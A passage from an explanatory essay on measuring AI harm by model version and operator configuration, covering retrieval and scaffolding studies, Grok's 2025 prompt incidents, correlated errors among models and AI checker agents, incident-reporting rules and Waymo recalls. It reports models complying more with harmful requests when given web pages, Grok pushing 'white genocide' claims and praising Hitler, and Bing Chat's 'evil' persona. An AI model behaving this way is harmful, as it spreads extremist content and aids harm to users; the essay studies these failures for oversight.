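An operator who lets a model look things up can make it less safe. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight models harmful requests with and without web pages on the same subject. Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised the score for harmful compliance by an average of 25%. The dangerous details in the replies came from the models' own knowledge, not from the pages.

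The harm score also depended on how the model received the page. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 2.66 when the model fetched the page and answered in one step, 2.47 when the page was already in the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page in response to a harmless message and received the harmful request afterwards. An operator could make that last change without altering the model's weights. Even with filters, compliance stayed above the level without web pages.

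*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) finds a similar weakness in models that handle images. It suggests that the tool output may obscure the harmful request, or that describing this output may take priority over safety.

Operators also build *scaffolds*, software that calls a model several times to complete one task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct use of six models with three scaffolds in 60,112 scored runs. In the "map-reduce" scaffold, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers. The analysis used a logistic regression like the one above, but without the operator term, and separately tested for an interaction between configuration and model. The differences between models were far too large to be due to chance.

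On a test of sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with map-reduce and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better, even though the average score changed by only 0.4 points. Across all the tests, Llama 4 scored about 3 points below DeepSeek V3.2 when used directly and about 13 points above it with map-reduce.

Part of this is a measurement problem. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually removed the answer options before the model worked on the parts. Gringras found that switching identical questions from multiple-choice to open-ended could change scores by 5 to 20 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that scores do not carry over between configurations than that map-reduce makes models dangerous. Gringras draws the first conclusion and recommends testing each configuration separately.

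Averages can also hide interactions between parts of a configuration. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) measured how many phishing attempts Gemini 3 Flash caught with neutral and security-minded wording in the system prompt and in the user's message. Security-minded wording in the user's message raised detection by an average of only 0.9 points. It raised detection from 52.8% to 67.4% when the system prompt was neutral, but lowered it from 98.5% to 85.7% when the system prompt already stressed security. An operator who added both would have caught fewer attacks than with the security-minded system prompt alone.

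### Grok in May and July 2025

Two public episodes with the chatbot Grok show how a configuration can go wrong. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, developed Grok and also owned X, the social network where Grok answered users' posts, so the developer and the operator were the same company.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 that morning and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor replies around the clock. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*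 (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update to the software around the model. The update had gone live at about 11 p.m. the night before and stayed active for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said the update had accidentally restored old instructions, and its staff ran experiments to find which lines were responsible. Those lines described Grok as not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that they made Grok copy the extremism of other posts in a thread, and it removed the old code.

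The experiments are good evidence that the configuration was a cause. They are weaker evidence for xAI's further claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Another model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler, in which case the harm depended on both the instructions and Grok's weights. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instructions and posts to a different model version.

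Outsiders could not easily check xAI's account either. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line xAI blamed, about offending people, did not appear in the history of its published prompts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a different line, added to the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) asked the company which of the checks it promised in May it had introduced.

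A harm rate for Grok's model version in July would have combined the 16 hours when a different configuration was live with the rest of the month. If harmful replies were 100 times as common as usual during those hours, and traffic was steady, the rate for the month would have roughly tripled with no change in the weights. Separating the two periods requires a log of when each configuration was live, accurate to the hour.

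Because xAI controlled the weights, the prompt and the site, the same staff could see the bad replies, test the instructions and remove them. If the operator had been a separate company, the developer might not have known that the instructions had changed, and each would have had reason to blame the other.

### Who can see what

When developer and operator are separate, neither usually holds all the data that the regression needs.

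| | Exposure | Configuration | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Traffic across all operators | Prompts, but often not the operator's own filters or permissions | Few |
| Operator | Its own traffic | Nearly all of it, except the weights | Complaints, refunds, medical or school records |
| Developer of an open-weight model | At best a count of downloads | Almost nothing | Mostly public reports |

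An operator with 20,000 conversations a month and a harm rate of 5 per 100,000 will average one harm a month and see none in more than a third of months, so it has little chance of noticing if the rate doubles. A developer with 500 such customers would have about 500 harms a month in its logs, enough to detect the change quickly. But if the operator is a hospital, the developer might see only that the model recommended a dangerous dose, while hospital staff know whether a patient took it. Contracts and privacy rules can also restrict what the developer sees. OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, for instance, left out business customers.

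Operators do not always record the data they would need to calculate harm rates. Khoo and colleagues obtained 26,525 messages from a teaching chatbot that several teachers used, but the logs contained no student IDs, so they could count unsafe messages but could not calculate a rate per student. The teachers they interviewed also said they could not realistically monitor every student's chats.

The problem is worse for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and run. No company sees all the traffic, and download counts are a poor measure of use, since one copy might serve a million people while another might never run. Operators can also fine-tune the weights or remove safeguards without telling anyone. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that deploy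 a model, not only its developer. That would improve the incident count, but calculating a rate would still require operators to report how much they use the model.

For closed models, a developer could label each conversation with a code that identifies the model version and configuration, and the operator could report harms under the same code. Neither would have to share its transcripts or customer records. The operator would still need to register changes to its filters and permissions, because the developer cannot see those changes.

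### Should the developer answer for foreseeable configurations?

Legal duties aside, people disagree about whether a developer is responsible when an operator's configuration makes its model harmful. The case for holding the developer responsible is strongest when it could easily have predicted and tested the configuration. A companion persona is an obvious use of a chatbot, and Lalwani and Salam's validating prompt is only three sentences long. Improving the model once could also protect the users of thousands of operators, many of which are too small to detect a problem themselves.

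Some models already resist harmful configurations. When Reani and colleagues instructed models to be deliberately unethical and psychologically harmful, GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the instruction in all 100 trials and DeepSeek's service blocked all 100, while Gemini 2.5 Flash complied every time. ForkLog reports a similar split in HumaneBench, Building Humane Technology's test of 15 models. Two-thirds became harmful when told to disregard people's interests, but GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. These results make it harder for a developer to argue that it could have done nothing, though a model that resists a crude instruction may still follow a subtler one.

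The operator chooses the prompt, knows who its users are and can often see when they come to harm. A developer cannot test every combination of prompt, tool and permission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed AI incidents and concluded that policies aimed only at models could neglect harms that arise when organisations integrate AI into their work. It also found only a weak link so far between a system's capabilities and the risk of harm. Matias and Zhang want regulators to judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and setting, which operators largely determine.

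Making developers responsible for every configuration would also encourage them to restrict what operators can do, even when a configuration has a legitimate use. For their cold persona, Reani and colleagues told three models to avoid empathy and human-like language, which a bank or hospital might reasonably want, but all three became warmer over 100 turns. The researchers see a good case for blocking an explicitly harmful persona and a much weaker one for preventing a neutral tone.

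Much of the disagreement is about what counts as foreseeable, and testing can settle part of it. A developer could publish harm rates for common configurations, such as a plain assistant, a companion, a tutor and an agent that can delete files. The developer would then have little excuse for ignoring a high rate in any of them, and an operator using a configuration that hadn't been tested would have good reason to run its own tests.

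If the developer in the invented example published only the overall harm rates, 13 per 100,000 conversations for the old version and 10.5 for the new one, a companion app's operator would have a reason to upgrade. But upgrading would raise the app's own rate from 40 to 60. If the developer published separate rates for each configuration, the operator could see this and keep the old version. An operator that upgraded anyway could not blame the developer for leaving it uninformed, although the developer would still have released a version it knew was worse for companion apps.

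## What changes when every copy of a model shares the same weights?

Thousands of operators can configure a model differently and still run the same weights. If those weights contain an undiscovered flaw, every copy has it, and harms that look like separate incidents may have a single origin. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for several failures that share one cause and so tend to occur together.

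Sharing weights does not make a version's harm rate harder to measure on the kinds of input it already receives. Each reply is a separate random draw, so for a fixed version and fixed inputs, one bad reply does not make another more likely. If a version causes 1,000 harms in a million conversations, its estimated harm rate is 1 in 1,000, give or take about 6%. The estimate is equally precise whether one copy handled all the conversations or a thousand copies did.

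Having many copies of a model does not help predict what that version will do in an untested situation, because the responses of copies given the same input differ only by chance. A thousand bank clerks, by contrast, would react to a new kind of fraud in many different ways, and some would probably notice it.

### One flaw in a million conversations

Suppose a new version has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that harms 1 conversation in 1,000, and otherwise does no harm. The expected number of harms in a million conversations is:

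0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10

The expected number of harms is 10, but the developer has a 99% chance of seeing none and a 1% chance of seeing about 1,000. If a version instead had a known rate of 1 in 100,000 and its failures were independent, the expected number would also be 10, and the actual number would usually be within about 3 of it.

The table also includes a case between these two, in which 100 unrelated versions each handle 10,000 conversations and each has its own 1% chance of having the flaw.

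| | Expected harms | Likely outcomes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, possible shared flaw | 10 | 99%: none; 1%: about 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 unrelated versions, each possibly flawed | 10 | 37%: none; 37%: about 10; 26%: about 20 or more | 10 |
| Independent failures at a known rate | 10 | Usually 7 to 13 | 3 |

Using 100 versions instead of one raises the chance of any harm from 1% to 63%, but makes 1,000 harms practically impossible. Although the average number of harms is the same, an insurer would prefer 100 versions because it would otherwise risk having to pay 1,000 claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from the insurance broker Aon that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price many linked losses from the failure of one AI provider.

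The real market is closer to the first row than the second. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold about 80% of the market for models that other companies build on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models, so one fault could cause harm in several sectors at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that backups and better detection reduce the risk from faults in individual agents, but only structural prevention reduces the risk that agents share. Its figures are illustrative and do not come from a real market.

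### What a clean record rules out

If a version has caused no harm in n independent trials, its true harm rate is probably below 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After 3,000 conversations without harm, for example, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

The limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for a trial in which no patient has a side effect:

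(1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05

rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Regulators use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that seeing no cases does not mean the drug has no risk. For an AI model, a developer would need three million conversations without a harm to put the upper limit on its rate at 1 in a million.

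In the example of the shared flaw, a flawed version would have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test conversations without harm. If the test finds no harm, the probability of the flaw therefore falls from 1% to about 0.05%. But this assumes that the test conversations resemble real use. Suppose the flaw appears only when the model has a certain tool, and the test did not include that tool. Versions with and without the flaw would then pass equally often, and the probability would still be 1% after three million conversations, no matter how many copies were tested.

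### When observations come in clusters

The rule of three also gives too low a limit when the trials are not independent. Fifty messages from one user tend to concern similar topics and to go well or badly together, so they carry less information than 50 messages from different users. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of observations ÷ design effect

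Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, such as messages per user. The correlation within clusters, ρ (rho), is 0 if one user's messages are no more alike in outcome than anyone else's, and 1 if they all have the same outcome. With 2,000 users, 50 messages each and ρ = 0.1:

design effect = 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9

effective sample size = 100,000 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 17,000

If none of these messages caused harm, the upper limit on the rate would be about 1 in 5,650, compared with 1 in 33,000 for 100,000 independent messages. Recruiting another 2,000 users would double the effective sample size, while collecting another 50 messages from each existing user would raise it only to about 18,300.

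Safety tests have clusters too, because developers often write many variations of the same prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a test with 25 variations of each prompt and ρ = 0.1 carries only 29% of the information its size suggests. It cites Anthropic's report that Claude 2, an older model, gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. For one of those four, about half of the sampled replies were bad. Counting every reply to that prompt as a separate test would greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence.

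Analysts can estimate the correlation from the data instead of assuming it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat the results in a cluster as one observation if they are all the same and as separate observations if they are unrelated. These work less well for small tests. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly gave accurate error margins at every sample size.

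A model version is a cluster that contains all its conversations. In the example of the shared flaw, the correlation between any two conversations is only about 0.001, too small to notice by comparing them. But with a million conversations, the design effect is about 1,000. The million conversations measure this version's own rate very well, but as evidence about what the next version from the same developer might do, they are worth only about 1,000 independent conversations.

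### Two agents with the same weights

Businesses sometimes have one AI agent check another's work. If each agent misses 1 error in 10 and they miss errors independently, 1 in 100 will get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 1 in 10 will get past both, the same as with one agent.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often pairs of agents fail together. They ran 18,000 missions, which were retail and financial tasks such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. In each mission, one agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code scored both. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, another Mistral model in 6,000, and a Google model in 6,000.

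| Second agent | It failed after the first succeeded | It failed after the first failed | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 1.4% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 20.8% | 97.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 6.0% | 87.3% | 79.4% | 107 |

When the two agents used the same model, both failed in 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. At least one agent failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 (90%) of those.

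The last column gives the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails after the first fails, divided by the odds that it fails after the first succeeds. This ratio is less sensitive to how often each agent fails. That matters because Ministral 8B, a weaker model, failed on its own in many missions, which lowered its overlap with the first agent. By this measure, changing the model clearly reduced the association between the two agents' failures. Changing the vendor as well had no further effect distinguishable from chance, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted one.

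The handoff could also explain these results, since a bad answer from the first agent may have caused the second to fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also ran tests in which two or three agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's work. Agents with the same model again failed together more often than agents with different models. In the three-agent tests, two of the agents always ran Mistral Small, and both failed in 83–85% of the missions where at least one of them did. The handoff may have contributed to the 90%, but it cannot account for most of it.

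Pairs with different models also failed together in most of the missions where either agent failed, so shared weights don't explain most of the overlap either. Some missions were probably just hard. The effect of sharing a model is the difference between the rows of the table, and even that is uncertain because the substitute models also differed in ability. The agents also ran at a low-randomness setting, which makes two copies behave more alike. The effect could be much larger or smaller for larger models or other kinds of work.

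When a task needs both agents to succeed, it is better for them to fail on the same missions. With the same model, both agents succeeded in 60% of missions, compared with the 38% expected if their failures were independent. The overlap is a problem when the second agent is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Models with different weights also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the other, which had 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

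More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Without that correction, accurate models would look similar just because they are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models to trade in 64 market scenarios. After accounting for the gap between price and true value, they also found that trades were more alike among more capable models.

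The evidence on vendors is less consistent. In Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data, coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by 2 to 7 percentage points. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect, but their study of seven models could easily have missed an effect of a few points, so the results may not conflict.

Some questions have a tempting wrong answer, which could lead models with little else in common to make the same mistake. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answer. After the correction, shared errors among the 38 models were still more common than chance would predict. They were about twice as common in the pairs with the most similar writing patterns as in the pairs with the least similar.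 Someone choosing a backup model may therefore learn more by comparing the models' outputs than by checking which companies made them.

Shared errors limit what a vote between models can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted those that got it right.

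The design effect also shows how little a second or third model can add. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Three forecasters with that correlation are worth:

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent forecasters

Errors by human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would be worth about 2.1 independent forecasters.

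People have common-cause failures too. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

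Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that took a majority vote. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173 each, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program. Voting did not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

### Do memory and tools make the copies different?

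Two copies of a model may have different instructions, tools, saved notes and conversation histories, so one could object that they are different units even if their weights are identical. Tieman and Markou similarly argue for comparing complete configurations of AI agents instead of models alone.

The objection is right that harm rates can vary widely between configurations of one version, as the experiments with system prompts showed. But copies with different rates can still fail for the same reason. Suppose the flaw in the earlier example appears only when the model has a tool for deleting files. If 5% of conversations have the tool and the flaw harms 1 in 50 of those, a flawed version will cause about 1,000 harms in a million conversations. Operators without the tool will see none of these harms, so their clean records are not evidence that the version is safe with it. Harm to the users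 of one operator that provides the tool is evidence of risk for every other operator that does, because their copies share the flaw.

A developer can replay a failed conversation on another copy with the same notes and history. If the failure recurs at the same rate, any copy in a similar situation is at risk of failing too.

Fine-tuning is a better reason to treat copies separately, because it changes the weights, but fine-tuned models can still inherit faults from the model they started from. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study by researchers at two insurers, found substantial correlations between the errors of models that shared an algorithm, training data or an underlying model. The models studied were small and are now old, so the correlations may differ in size for current models.

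Shared context can also cause agents to fail together. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that this can happen even to agents with entirely different models if they all rely on the same corrupted search index or faulty data feed. Ross and colleagues tested something similar in a simulated market. With accurate information, prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same commentary, which falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline, and only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades moved the price in the right direction. The commentary also told the traders to use the lower value, so part of the effect may come from following instructions rather than believing the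 false claim.

Copies can influence one another through outputs that users post online. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recounts that in early 2023 users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to play an "evil" persona and posted the results. The chatbot then found those posts and used them as context in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out.

### One failure and one fix

Copies of a model share its flaws, so a single failure can change the estimated harm rate for all of them. In the original example, a sound version does no harm, so one harm proves that the version is flawed and raises the expected number of harms in the next million conversations from 10 to 1,000. If failures were independent and occurred at a known rate of 1 in 100,000, the forecast would stay at 10 after one harm.

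Real versions cause some harm even without a serious flaw. If a sound version caused harm in 1 conversation in a million, finding harm in one randomly chosen conversation would raise the probability of the flaw from 1% to about 91%. A harmful transcript found by searching millions of conversations would be much weaker evidence. A developer that traces a harm to the weights has a much stronger reason to warn other operators, starting with those whose configurations are similar.

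A fix can also reach every copy. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o for its users, and a fleet-wide recall can change the software in every driverless car a company runs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that AI companies rebuild much of their technology every few months, which gives hidden flaws less time to cause losses. But a bad update spreads just as quickly, and suddenly withdrawing a popular model can change the risks for many businesses at once. Developers also cannot repair open weights that others have already downloaded.

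Releasing a version gradually limits the damage from a shared flaw. If the developer in the example first gives the new version 1% of the million conversations, a flawed version will cause about 10 harms in that group, and almost certainly at least one. The developer can then stop the rollout before the other 990 or so occur. This works only if someone detects the early harms and the first users encounter the conditions that trigger the flaw.

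Backup models are another protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most application developers keep one ready with a different provider, and that each provider offers several model families that fail in different ways. A backup is very useful when a provider has an outage or withdraws a model, but it is less reliable against mistakes because models from different providers make many of the same ones.

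### How many versions support a general claim?

Studies often use a few models to support claims about AI models in general, such as that newer models are safer or that fine-tuning weakens safeguards. For such claims, the number of versions matters more than the number of conversations. A study that compares five versions from 2025 with five from 2026 has ten units, even if it includes ten million conversations. Treating repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is an error called *pseudoreplication*.

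*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, explains that standard corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters to be reliable. With 11 to 20 models, a statistical test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8–12% of the time. Tieman and Markou avoided a similar mistake in their study. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, but the pairs overlap, so they based their error margins on the number of models.

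Even the number of versions can overstate the evidence, because many versions are closely related. Kim and colleagues found two of Meta's Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Counting them as two independent models would add almost no evidence to a study but make its results look more certain. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one substitute from the same vendor and one from another, so they warn against using their result to set a general policy on vendors.

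An operator choosing between two versions can largely ignore this problem, because it needs only those two versions' harm rates, measured in its own configuration. A regulator that wants a rule for all fine-tuned models needs evidence from many versions, preferably from several unrelated families.

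## Which units do reporting rules, recalls and courts use?

Most laws on AI incidents require companies to report individual events, but few require the information needed to calculate a rate. Vehicle regulators also start with individual events, but they can then recall software from a whole fleet or bar it from one kind of road. A court usually hears the case of one injured person, although a claim that a product's design is defective concerns every copy.

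### What companies have to report

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports | Version? | Configuration? | Exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident", such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure | Providers of high-risk AI systems | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the general-purpose AI code | A serious incident | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The model involved | Partly, in the analysis of the cause | No |
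| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches, loss of control | A few frontier developers | No | No | No |
| US crash-reporting order | Certain crashes soon after automation was in use | Named manufacturers and operators | Yes, though companies can ask to keep it confidential | Partly, such as whether the car was in conditions it can handle | No |

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident once it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later work on the causes. This helps with attribution because investigators may need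 to test the original version and configuration.

The reporting duty in Article 73 seems to have taken effect on its original start date, 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed many duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes that delay as covering duties in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. However, the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so authorities may struggle to enforce Article 73 for now.

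An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system under the Act. If its model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk", Article 55 has required the developer to report serious incidents since August 2025. Developers who sign the voluntary code that accompanies the Act also agree to name the model, describe the chain of events, analyse the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and report related patterns from their monitoring. A death linked to a companion app that runs on a smaller model might fall under neither the high-risk rules nor Article 55.

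The EU also requires continuous monitoring, through Article 72 for high-risk systems and the code for the largest models. This monitoring is well suited to collecting exposure data, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor the code prescribes a method of analysis. A company could probably comply with both without calculating a harm rate.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. A report under SB 53 includes the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. That may be enough to start an investigation into the few catastrophes these laws cover, but it would be of little use for more common harms.

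Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents and found that rules about single events miss harm that accumulates. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. At the peak of one episode the researchers examined, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. They suggest that each image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the whole episode would rate 4 or 5.

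EU rules require banks and other financial firms to add together technical incidents that share a root cause. The same approach would work for a burst of deepfakes but less well for emotional dependence, which has no clear beginning or end. For harms of that kind, Gomez and colleagues would copy the way banks monitor fraud, by setting a tolerance and escalating when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Because the trigger would be a rate, developers would have to report exposure.

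### Crashes and miles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, issued the US crash-reporting order. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, the order covers a crash if automation was in use during the 30 seconds before it and if, for example, the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian. The order was due to expire in April 2026. In May NHTSA asked for approval to reinstate the data collection for three years, and it has also planned a permanent rule.

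NHTSA's current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It dropped some of the reporting that earlier versions required, which Consumer Reports criticized in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025). Mengesha and colleagues' comparison of driverless crashes in 2024 and 2025 spans that change, so the new rule could account for part of the fall they found in crashes per mile. NHTSA also warns that its counts can include the same crash more than once, when two companies report it and the reports have too little detail to be matched.

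California has gone further in requiring exposure data. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to report miles travelled as well as collisions, system failures and stranded vehicles. Mileage matters because crash counts depend partly on how much a fleet drives. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

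### From one school bus to 3,067 cars

A December 2025 recall shows how vehicle regulation extends from a single event to a fleet. In October, after media reports of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 2,000 vehicles. Its information request covered every US vehicle with Waymo's fifth-generation system, not just the car in the reports, and defined that system to include software, hardware and data on or off the vehicle. According to Brady (2025), the agency reasoned that similar incidents were likely because Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles and were adding 2 million a week.

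Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses to a range of software releases, from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Together, the two sometimes caused a car that had stopped for a school bus to drive on as if it were in the way. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in the rate of such events.

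The filing lists 3,067 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect, because they all had the same software. That includes vehicles that had never encountered a school bus. For a mechanical defect such as a bad weld, the figure might be 2%, because only some units would have left the factory with it.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November. At 2 million miles a week, that is roughly 0.9 citations per million miles. A better denominator would be the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. If they had met 6,000 (an invented number), the same 12 citations would give a rate of 1 in 500, which sounds much more alarming than 0.9 per million miles.

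In January 2026, after the recall, a Waymo was involved in another school-bus incident in Austin, which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining. In November NHTSA began asking whether the fix had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after the fix. This means that the fix was incomplete or that there was a second cause. The fix may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the faulty releases were on the road for about two months and the repaired software had been there for about a year. If violations fell from six a month to three, there would be 12 before the fix and 36 after it.

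### Recalling software and restricting a road

Waymo's later recalls use other units. In April and May 2026, 13 of its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers only the 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless driving on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a recall over flooded roads, covers the system as it was before "operational changes" on 20 April. In the terms used for chatbots, the flood recall's unit is closer to a configuration than to a version, which is the unit in the school-bus recall.

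Waymo updated its software for construction zones in June and returned to the freeways. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

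The department imposed the freeway ban by changing Waymo's permit, according to Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rides on other streets continued. The order applies only in California, but Waymo paused its freeway rides in other states too. Waymo filed a federal recall on 19 November, before it had a fix.

The two measures act on different parts of the total:

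expected harm = freeway miles × freeway harm rate + other miles × other harm rate

A recall is meant to lower the freeway harm rate in every car with the faulty software, while the restriction sets driverless freeway miles to zero. The restriction works immediately and doesn't require anyone to know the cause, which is a large advantage when a previous repair has just failed. But it doesn't fix the software that misread the cones, and the cars still use that software on city streets, which also have construction zones.

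A restriction can also move the risk somewhere else. If a fleet drives 10 million freeway miles with 0.3 injury crashes per million miles, and all of that driving shifts to city streets with a rate of 0.7, injury crashes rise from 3 to 7. The restriction is still worth having if it prevents a rare accident that the 0.3 does not yet reflect, such as a car hitting a road crew at speed. Nobody had been hurt in the construction zones, so the department was acting on a hazard rather than a measured harm rate. I think that was reasonable, because the cars had repeated the mistake after a repair.

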